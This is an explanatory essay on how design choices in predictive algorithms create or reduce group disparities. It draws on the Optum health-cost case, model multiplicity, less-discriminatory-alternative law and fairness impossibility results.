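Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

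The tool did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. With R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of illnesses, the researchers found roughly this:

E[C | R, black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, black] > E[H | R, white]

Patients with the same score had similar average costs whatever their race, but the black patients were sicker. Both findings can be true because black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery in hospital and saw fewer specialists, but cost more in emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers cite earlier work on possible reasons. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and child care even when insured, some doctors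 treat black patients differently, and many black patients distrust the health system.

The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses that the hospital could only count after giving out the places, so the result is not a forecast of what a new target would achieve.

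Their experiment with new models is a better guide to what the designers could have done. They trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target, and tested them on patients whose data they had not used for training. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
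|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of selected patients who were black. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. *Introducing the Team Card* describes the choice as one between reducing costs and widening access to care. A statistician can calculate the trade-off, but the calculation doesn't determine which goal should come first.

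Cost was also the conventional choice. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* calls it a common benchmark, and the Society of Actuaries used it to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. A count of illnesses is imperfect too, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

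### From the data to the doctor

Developers choose the inputs and the population as well as the target, as *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) sets out. The care tool used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, so people without insurance, who make no claims, could not get a score. Adding inputs does not always improve a tool. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a tool finds when its target is a flawed stand-in. For instance, distance from a hospital might help a model predict low spending without being a sign of good health.

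The choice of loss function can matter too. Under squared error, a $20,000 mistake about one patient counts as much as $2,000 mistakes about a hundred patients, while under absolute error it counts only as much as ten of the smaller mistakes. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that a loss function that treats all errors equally may favour the majority group when a minority has few records.

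*The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021) describes how casually researchers can discuss such choices. In 2018, a team at a New York research lab had a new machine learning technique and was looking for a goal that would show it off. "Your objective function is subjective," a senior researcher told his colleagues. He meant it as practical advice that they could automate the rest more easily once they had fully described a goal.

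A developer can also impose a fairness constraint, such as equal error rates or calibration. Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. The two constraints conflict except in special cases such as perfect prediction (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*), so someone has to choose between them. In the care programme, requiring calibration for cost would have helped little, because the tool was already close to calibrated for cost.

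The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. A percentile threshold fixes the number of candidates but not how ill they have to be, so if all the patients became sicker, no more of them would qualify. The researchers' simulation also kept the number of places fixed. A health system could help more sick patients by hiring more nurses, but a comparison of models doesn't include that option.

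A high score did not guarantee a place, because enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and on doctors. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3 per cent of the sample. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identifies the seller as Optum. In a news report stored in the AI Incident Database, the company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" and said that the cost model was only one of many elements in the selection and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

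The enrolment figures barely support this defence. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses in each band, the share would have been 26.9 per cent. Doctors may have had good reasons for individual choices, but those choices together corrected very little of the disparity.

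According to Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is* (2021), human discretion can also make a disparity worse, as it did in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a recommendation to grant bail if the defendant was black.

### After the study

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, so it doesn't show how many more black patients later got a nurse. Obermeyer and colleagues began an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer, hoping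 to build the change into a later version.

New York's financial and health regulators also responded, writing to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, in 2019, according to news coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. A rival vendor, Milliman, responded by testing its own scores for racial bias using similar measures. It said its models do not use past costs as inputs, partly because poor care can inflate a patient's bills. Obermeyer and colleagues had criticised a different decision, the choice to predict future costs, which a model can do without using past costs.

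In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, these include risk assessment tools, and organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to identify the risks of discrimination. They had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the department's enforcement plans as unclear. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025. The department's June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions, which include the one on decision tools, remain in force.

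The rule puts this duty on the organisations that use a tool, but in the Optum case the manufacturer chose the target. A hospital can ask a vendor what its score predicts and refuse to buy the tool, but it usually can't retrain the model. Researchers have since worked on making targets easier to compare. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for choosing between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness with only 1,024 patient records.

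### How a company settles on a target

Obermeyer and colleagues could see that the manufacturer had chosen to predict cost, but they did not observe it making that choice. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, watched a company make this kind of choice. They use the term "problem formulation" for turning a loose aim into a prediction task. One of them spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and conducted more than 50 interviews there.

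A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit or little credit history. It sold these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but his colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. The definition changed several times:

1. The business team decided that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance.
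2. Dealers had different approval processes, so the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp.
3. The team turned to credit scores as a substitute for those decisions. The law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without people's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads.
4. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances, so the team settled on predicting whether a score was above or below 500. This also saved a data scientist much of the work of reconciling the ranges.

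The model did little better than chance on leads in the range around 500. The team tried free tax data, decided against paying for better data, and eventually halted the project.

Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, and each link changed who might get a loan. Matching people to dealers would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching one. Under the 500 rule, a person with a lower score might never reach a dealer, even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, so it wasn't clearly fairer. Nobody at CarCorp explicitly debated these consequences. Business requirements and the availability of data influenced the choice much more than ethical commitments did, and the price of new datasets limited it further.

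The project is more useful as evidence against technological determinism than as evidence that the final target harmed anyone, since it never reached customers. Passi and Barocas say this determinism pervades discussion of data science, and describe it as the assumption that it is obvious in advance which questions data science can answer. Their example is universities that use predictions to split one poor student's $20,000 scholarship into four discounts for wealthier applicants. One writer they cite holds that data mining increasingly structures such recruitment, while another blames the goal people gave it. Passi and Barocas think both leave out the long process of turning a goal into something a model can predict.

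The CarCorp case is also difficult for critics who want to name a responsible designer. People made every choice, but each person worked on a problem that someone else had already narrowed, and the project manager's request for better leads did not include a cut-off at 500.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar improvisation when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. Their interviewees usually began with whatever data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. They weighed five things:

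- whether the target measured the right concept
- how well a model could predict it
- how simple it was
- whether it would work elsewhere
- what it would cost to use

The designers were most flexible about whether they were measuring the right thing. Several had strict cut-offs for predictive accuracy, and one used a score of 0.7 on a common scale, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to decide whether to go ahead with a project. But another suggested predicting whether university applicants would get a grade average above 3.0 because other teams had done so. Such borrowing helps explain how cost could become the standard target across an industry without each company examining the choice for itself.

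Data scientists can also compromise out of consideration for the people a system serves. One who was building a mathematics tutoring platform accepted an imperfect measure because extra tests would have taken pupils away from lessons. The fifteen data scientists interviewed came from the researchers' professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence of how data scientists reason than of how common that reasoning is.

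### Is bias only a data problem?

Engineers sometimes argue that a biased system has simply learned from biased data. The best-known dispute about this concerned a program that portrays people rather than allocating goods. In June 2020, PULSE, a Duke University program that turns pixelated photographs into sharp ones, turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, PULSE generates a new face that would match the blurred picture if pixelated, rather than recovering the original, and many different faces meet that condition.

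Yann LeCun, Facebook's AI chief, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." The Gradient recounts that he blamed PULSE's training set, which contained mostly photographs of white people, and said the same system would make everyone look African if developers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected to tracing bias only to data. VentureBeat quotes her saying in a tutorial that fairness "is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math" but also about society. LeCun later wrote in a 17-tweet thread that he had not meant data was the only source of bias in general, though he still thought it was the source in PULSE.

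By the end, they disagreed less about causes than the argument suggested. PULSE's creators also blamed the training data. When they used a more diverse set, the program's accuracy with respect to race still ranged from 79 to 90 per cent, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. This suggests that replacing a dataset doesn't completely fix the problem, though it doesn't refute LeCun, since the more diverse data may still have been unbalanced.

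Hooker (2021) argues more generally, in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, that designers can make a model worse for small groups even without changing the data. A summary of Hooker's argument by the research organisation FinRegLab gives two examples: how long developers train a model, and whether they use differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that a model reveals little about any individual. The noise obscures rare patterns more easily than common ones. Hooker also doubts that developers can rely on cleaning the data, because real data is messy and they can't anticipate every feature that will cause problems.

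The care programme is a harder test of the slogan because its spending records could be perfectly accurate. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks, although it was a poor stand-in for need among people with unequal access to care. Yet Obermeyer and colleagues describe the remedy as changing the data they feed the algorithm, specifically the labels, which are the recorded outcomes it learns to predict. This counts as a data problem only if "data" includes the choice of target. Either way, people at the manufacturer chose cost, just as someone chose the photographs for PULSE.

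The sociologist Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, warns that people can deflect responsibility by blaming biased data, which places the problem outside AI and so outside the developers' job. This works only if listeners think the developers had no choice of dataset. Sometimes they had none, as when dealers withheld their decisions from CarCorp, but a company in that position can still decide not to build the system. Unbiased data is not a sufficient defence either. *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* describes a hypothetical lender whose data is entirely unbiased but whose system still harms borrowers because of what the lender built it to optimise.

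## How much choice designers have among equally accurate models

Even after a lender has decided to predict defaults and has gathered its records, choosing a model is not purely technical, because there is usually no single most accurate one. Developers can build many models that make about the same number of mistakes but make them about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity.

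Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, trace the existence of multiple equally accurate models to ordinary decisions, such as which facts to use as inputs, which past cases to train on, what type of model to build and which random numbers to start from. Comparing these models is therefore a way to measure how much discretion designers have. If they all produced the same gap between two groups, it would make little sense to blame the gap on whoever picked the model, but the choice matters if the gaps differ widely.

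### The set of good models

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, give this idea a precise form. They start from a benchmark, such as the credit score a bank already uses, and collect every model whose average error, or loss, is at most slightly worse:

G = all models f in F with loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(benchmark)

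F is again the set of candidate models, and δ is a small margin, such as 0.01 for 1 per cent. Other researchers use the best model they can find as the benchmark. G is the set of good models. Coston and colleagues' method finds the smallest and largest disparity between groups that a model in G can produce, and the distance between the two is a reasonable measure of discretion:

discretion = largest disparity in G − smallest disparity in G

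Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. If it lent to everyone, 60 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay. The lender's developers have built two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved and would repay | 50 | 42 |
| Group A: approved and would default | 10 | 7 |
| Group B: approved and would repay | 25 | 33 |
| Group B: approved and would default | 5 | 8 |
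| Loans made | 90 | 90 |
| Defaults | 15 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Gap in approval rates | 30 points | 8 points |

The lender makes 90 loans and loses money on 15 of them with either model, so it has no obvious commercial reason to prefer one. If these two models have the largest and smallest gaps among the equally accurate models, the designers can change the gap by up to 22 percentage points through their choice of model.

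Choosing Model 2 would still deny loans to at least 11 people in group A who would get them under Model 1, and they could fairly ask why. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim's answer that nobody is entitled to have a lender use one model instead of an equally accurate one. The same answer would apply to a group B applicant rejected under Model 1, so the case for Model 2 has to rest on the size of the gap, not on what the lender owed any individual.

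Using their method on real data, Coston and colleagues built a credit-scoring model with a smaller disparity than the benchmark's. They also audited COMPAS and found that its scores produced a larger disparity between black and white defendants than any model in the set of good models. That result depends on which models they included in the set, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole disparity was unavoidable when predicting re-arrest.

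Black and colleagues argue that designers' discretion often grows as models improve. Perfect models would all agree, but today's models are far from perfect. Developers tend to gain accuracy by making models more complex, and a complex model's individual predictions are more sensitive to small changes in training.

A choice among equally accurate models can also help a company disguise a disparity. Black and colleagues cite two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone, although one appeared to rely on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A lender could switch from the first model to the second and advertise it as neutral without changing any decisions.

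### A multiverse of design decisions

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) borrowed multiverse analysis from psychology, where researchers worried that published results depended on unreported choices about how to analyze the data. Researchers using this method list the decisions, run the analysis with every combination of options and compare the results.

Simson and colleagues trained models to predict who had public health insurance, using American census survey records of people under 65 who earned less than $30,000 a year. They varied nine design decisions, including whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, whether to sort ages into bands, which of four types of model to use and where to set the cut-off. This produced 61,440 combinations. For each one, they recorded the gap between racial groups in true positive rates or in false positive rates,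 whichever was larger. A score of 0 means the groups have equal rates, and 1 is the worst possible result.

The fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. That range overstates the choice open to a developer who insists on accuracy, because some models were more accurate than others, classifying between 42 and 72 per cent of people correctly. But accuracy was only weakly correlated with the fairness score (0.19), and most of the models did about equally well on another common measure of performance while differing widely in fairness.

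Much of the variation came from decisions that few people would regard as moral ones. How the researchers split the records into training and test sets accounted for 37.5 per cent of the variance in the fairness score, the interaction between that split and the cut-off for another 31.3 per cent, and the cut-off alone for 8.1 per cent. The metric may be partly responsible for the variation, because it measured the largest gap between any two of nine racial categories. The smallest category made up about 0.01 per cent of the training data, so a handful of people could raise a score to 1.

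Simson and colleagues then changed only how they evaluated the models. They could compare white people with everyone else or compare all the groups separately, leave out small groups, or test the model on a single region. These options gave 28 ways to score each model. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the method, and for 5.8 per cent it ranged from 0 to 1. A company that wanted to look fair could therefore keep its model and choose a favourable test, which the researchers call fairness hacking.

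More recent work considers only models within the set of good models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) provides ways to sample models from the set, find the fairest and calculate how likely a person's prediction is to change from one model to another. Citing that research, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that a model picked at random from the set may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one. Developers who consider only accuracy take roughly the same risk.

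### The less discriminatory alternative

American discrimination law has given some developers a reason to look for fairer models. A disparate treatment claim requires that someone discriminated intentionally or explicitly took a characteristic such as race into account, which the makers of a scoring model seldom do. Disparate impact claims also cover policies that look neutral but put one group at an avoidable disadvantage. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe how such a case proceeds:

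1. The plaintiff shows a disparity, for example that a lender approves fewer women than men.
2. The lender replies that its model meets a business need, such as predicting defaults accurately.
3. The plaintiff can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, which meets the same need equally well with a smaller disparity.

Someone suing a lender for discrimination would want to find an equally accurate model that produces a smaller disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, reject the common assumption that reducing a disparity must reduce accuracy. They argue that organisations using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models themselves. This makes practical sense, because a rejected applicant rarely has the lender's data.

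A less discriminatory model is hard to define. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves every past borrower who repaid, rejects those who didn't, and approves every new applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the lender's old data and show no disparity on the new data, but no bank could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that measured results alone can't determine whether a model qualifies. Under their definition, a court should ask whether a rival model can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity in selection rates.

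*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether any alternative exists, given limited data, but uses a stricter definition, under which the alternative must be at least as accurate for each group separately. For the invented lender, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 raises the share of correct decisions in group B from 70 to 75 per cent but lowers it in group A from 80 to 75 per cent. Model 2 could therefore count as an alternative under Laufer and colleagues' definition, but not under the stricter one.

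A lender may choose between two models that look equally fair before launch, then learn from later applicants' data that the one it rejected would have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues think courts should use only the data from before launch to judge whether the lender did something wrong. The later data is more useful for deciding what the lender should do next.

### How hard is the search?

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. But they also prove that a company with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. If the law requires only that companies avoid significant and unnecessary disparities, the difficulty of finding the perfect model is a poor excuse for not looking for a less discriminatory one.

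They also tested simple searches. Using a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, they retrained models on random samples of the data or with different random starting numbers. From up to 100 versions at a time, they chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of records and checked it on another. This reduced the disparity by an average of 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model and search. Random forest models also became slightly more useful by the researchers' measure, while logistic regression models became less useful. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the initial disparity was tiny, they found no statistically significant reduction.

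These reductions are much smaller than the invented lender's 22 points, but the searches covered only close relatives of the original model and did not train any model to reduce disparity. On the income data, the searches picked the version with the smallest disparity on new records only 30 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the method. An honest company will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing companies for that alone.

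### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A company might also argue that a smaller disparity necessarily means worse predictions. Laufer and colleagues show when this is true for a fixed population. They measure a model's usefulness, U, as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of a false positive. If group 1 has the higher base rate (the share of people with the outcome), a rule with no disparity and at least the same usefulness exists as long as U is no higher than:

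U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (base rate 1 − base rate 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome. For the invented lender with λ = 1, U* is about 0.91. Both of its models score only about 0.52, because each approves 75 of the 110 people who would repay and 15 of the 90 who would default.

If the lender knew in advance who would repay, it would approve 60 people in group A and 50 in group B, a gap of 10 points. It could close the gap by refusing ten people in group A who would have repaid, and would still make the right decision about 190 of its 200 applicants. Differing base rates therefore don't force a model with 75 per cent accuracy to have a gap, though this doesn't prove that a real lender, which can't know who will repay, can build a model without one.

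In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object that papers often discuss the "cost of fairness" but hardly ever the cost of accuracy, which implies that only fairness needs to be justified. Accuracy also usually means agreement with recorded labels. If a bank's records wrongly mark creditworthy black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that copies those labels will look accurate, and a fairer model that is closer to the truth will seem to perform worse.

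### Enforcement in 2026

The legal pressure to search for less discriminatory models has weakened considerably. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This matters because, as Black and colleagues note, the Act itself doesn't spell out disparate impact, and that reading came from official guidance. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes an earlier challenge.

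Other agencies have taken the same direction:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports.
- The Education Department followed in July and now requires proof of intent, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
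- The Federal Trade Commission has ended enforcement of disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August.
- The Department of Health and Human Services dropped the standard in a final rule on Title VI, the federal civil rights provision covered in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).
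- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for employers, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender or employer may therefore still have to defend its choice of model, but federal officials are now much less likely to ask about it.

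### What no choice of model can remove

Some disparities remain whichever model the designers choose. When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a score can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates across those groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved one version of this in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova another in 2017.

Suppose a score estimates each person's probability of a new arrest. If it is calibrated, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 will have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score, so the average score in a group must equal the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who go on to have a new arrest, and y the average score of everyone else. For scores, the equivalent of equal error rates is that x and y are the same in both groups. Each group's overall average is then px + (1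 − p)y, which must equal p. If the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Everyone who will be arrested again must get a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

Chouldechova's version concerns tools that either flag a person or don't. In an example with 1,000 people in each group, 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second will have a new arrest. The tool flags 60 per cent of those people in each group, and three-quarters of its flags are correct in both groups. In the first group, it flags 300 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the 500 people with no new arrest. In the second, it flags 120 correctly and 40 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 800 people with no new arrest.

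The designers could raise the second group's rate of wrongful flags to 20 per cent, or 160 people. But then, even if the tool flagged all 200 people who would have a new arrest, only 56 per cent of its flags in that group would be correct. They could instead make the tool flag fewer people in the first group, 75 correctly and 25 wrongly. In both groups, three-quarters of its flags would then be correct, and it would wrongly flag 5 per cent of the people with no new arrest. But it would flag only 15 per cent of the people who would have a new arrest in the first group, against 60 per cent in the second. As long as the tool flags some people wrongly, the designers can equalise any two of these three rates but not all three.

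The proofs treat the base rates as given, but policing affects recorded arrests, and a developer who chooses a different target variable may face a different gap in base rates. A court could also respond to a flag by offering the person a lift to their hearing instead of jailing them. The error rates would still be unequal, but a wrongful flag would do far less damage.

### How far a disparity is a decision

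The lender could have avoided 22 points of Model 1's 30-point approval gap without losing any money, but that doesn't mean anyone chose those points. Black and colleagues, in *Model Multiplicity*, distinguish a random choice, which someone deliberately leaves to chance, from an arbitrary one, which people make without thinking or even without knowing they had a choice. A lender that never compared the two models made an arbitrary choice. If it could easily have retrained its model a hundred times, it is still responsible for not looking for alternatives. But if the two models looked equally fair before launch, the extra gap was bad luck at first and became a decision only when the lender saw the results and kept Model 1.

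The other 8 points can't be blamed on the choice among equally accurate models. They may come from earlier decisions about the data and the target, or from differences in wealth and employment that no one at the lender created. If all the models learned from the same flawed records, they may reject the same creditworthy people, and comparing them would show no discretion at all.

Designers' discretion also depends on the margin δ. A lender that would accept a 5 per cent increase in loss has at least as many models to choose from as one that would accept only 1 per cent, and the smallest gap it can achieve may be lower. A data scientist can calculate what each margin would allow, but usually needs someone else's permission to accept the higher loss.

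## Who controls the objective: owners, profit and power

Data scientists need permission from someone who usually answers to the organisation's owners, and the owners paid for the model with an aim in mind. A lender's owners want borrowers who repay, and an employer's want productive staff. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2021) argue that such aims go unquestioned under the leading definitions of fairness. Kasy is an economist, and Abebe is the computer scientist whose research agenda Reiber criticised.

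According to Kasy and Abebe, these definitions of fairness require a decision-maker to treat people of equal "merit" equally, regardless of group, and merit means whatever serves the decision-maker's objective. They prefer to ask how a system affects inequality and who gets to choose its objective.

### Equal treatment for equal merit

Kasy and Abebe describe a decision-maker, such as an employer, who makes the same yes-or-no decision about many people. W is 1 if the employer hires someone and 0 if not. M is the person's merit, here their productivity, and c is the cost of hiring them, here the wage. The employer wants to maximise

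µ = E[W × (M − c)]

where E means the average over all applicants. In this case µ is profit. The employer can't observe M directly, so it predicts M from the facts it has about each applicant, X:

m(X) = E[M | X]

The most profitable policy is to hire everyone for whom m(X) is greater than c.

The fairness test they concentrate on is predictive parity. With A marking the two groups, it requires

E[M | W = 1, A = 1] = E[M | W = 1, A = 0]

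The people hired from each group should be equally productive on average. COMPAS came fairly close to passing a test of this kind, since defendants labeled higher-risk had similar re-arrest rates in both groups.

Now suppose that merit is also binary, so that M is 1 for a good worker and 0 for a bad one, and that the wage is between 0 and 1. If the employer can predict M perfectly, it hires all the good workers and nobody else. The average merit of the people it hires is then 1 in both groups, so it passes, even if it hires 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other. It would also pass a test of equal error rates, because it makes no errors.

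An employer can fail such a fairness test by putting prejudice ahead of profit, by measuring productivity badly or by predicting it imperfectly. All of these also tend to cost the employer money. Kasy and Abebe conclude that the test offers little basis for criticism, because it mostly detects employers' failures to pursue their own aim of profit.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, describes an invented company that promotes whoever an algorithm expects to contribute most to profits. The company passes over two black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because the algorithm predicts that Lakisha will have children and Jamal will have to care for elderly relatives, so neither may be available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system isn't biased, since it maximises profits as intended. In another example, an auditor finds that a university discriminates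 because it accepts lower predicted grades from applicants in underrepresented groups.

The mathematical result is narrower than these stories suggest because it depends on merit being yes-or-no, as another of Kasy and Abebe's examples happens to show. In one group, equal numbers of applicants have productivity of 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the other, half have 1 and half have 2. An employer that sees productivity perfectly and maximises profit hires everyone with at least 1. It still fails the fairness test, because the people it hires average 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second.

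Kasy replies that approximately maximising profit also approximately satisfies the leading fairness tests, and that the conflicts between the tests disappear as prediction approaches perfection. But prediction is rarely perfect. COMPAS, for example, classified only about 65 per cent of the defendants in ProPublica's table correctly. When predictions are wrong this often, a fairness test can still reveal a great deal of unfairness that the owner's objective doesn't justify.

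Kasy and Abebe also set aside tests that don't involve merit, such as whether a lender approves equal shares of two groups. American disparate impact law starts from a gap between such shares, but the business-need defence brings the owner's objective back in, so their criticism applies better to the law than to the statistical test.

### What a system does to inequality

To measure a system's effect on inequality, Kasy and Abebe replace merit with an outcome that matters to the people it decides about, such as income or days in jail. Each person has two possible outcomes, Y¹ if the decision is yes and Y⁰ if it is no, and experiences one of them:

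Y = W × Y¹ + (1 − W) × Y⁰

The researcher chooses a measure of inequality or welfare, ν, such as the variance of incomes or the gap between two groups' average incomes. For a small change in the decision rule, the effect on that measure is

dν = E[dw(X) × n(X)]

Here dw(X) is the change in the chance of a yes for people with facts X, and n(X) is the expected effect on ν of saying yes to one more such person.

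One of their examples shows how a reform can make an employer fairer by the merit test while making society less equal. There are four equally common types of applicant. Without a job, members of the better-off group have a living standard of 1 and members of the worse-off group have 0. A job adds 1. The government at first subsidizes employers for hiring from the worse-off group, then abolishes the subsidy.

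| Type of applicant | Living standard with the subsidy | Living standard after abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off group, productive | 2 (hired) | 2 (hired) |
| Better-off group, unproductive | 1 (not hired) | 1 (not hired) |
| Worse-off group, productive | 1 (hired) | 1 (hired) |
| Worse-off group, unproductive | 1 (hired) | 0 (not hired) |

With the subsidy, everyone hired from the better-off group is productive but only half of those hired from the worse-off group are, so the employer fails the merit test. Without the subsidy, the employer passes, but the gap between the groups' average living standards doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the variance of living standards rises from 3/16 to 1/2.

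Some of this loss occurs because the employer now hires two types of applicant instead of three, and the example leaves out whoever paid for the subsidy. It still shows that whether an employer rewards productivity consistently is a separate question from whether people end up more equal, though the two are easy to confuse. The employer maximises its income throughout, and the government changed who got jobs by changing what was profitable.

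Kasy and Abebe also applied their method to ProPublica's data on COMPAS. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. The first lowered every black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. The second gave the maximum score to everyone re-arrested within two years and the minimum to everyone else. They then estimated how long each defendant would have spent in jail.

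| Scores | Re-arrested, among those scored above 4 (black / white) | Average days in jail (black / white) | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 |

The scores get fairer by the merit test from one row to the next. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between and within racial groups also grows at each step. Inequality does grow at each step in the population as a whole, where the range of jail time covering the middle half of defendants widens from about 24 days to 25 and then 60. But the racial gap grows only at the first step and shrinks very slightly at the second.

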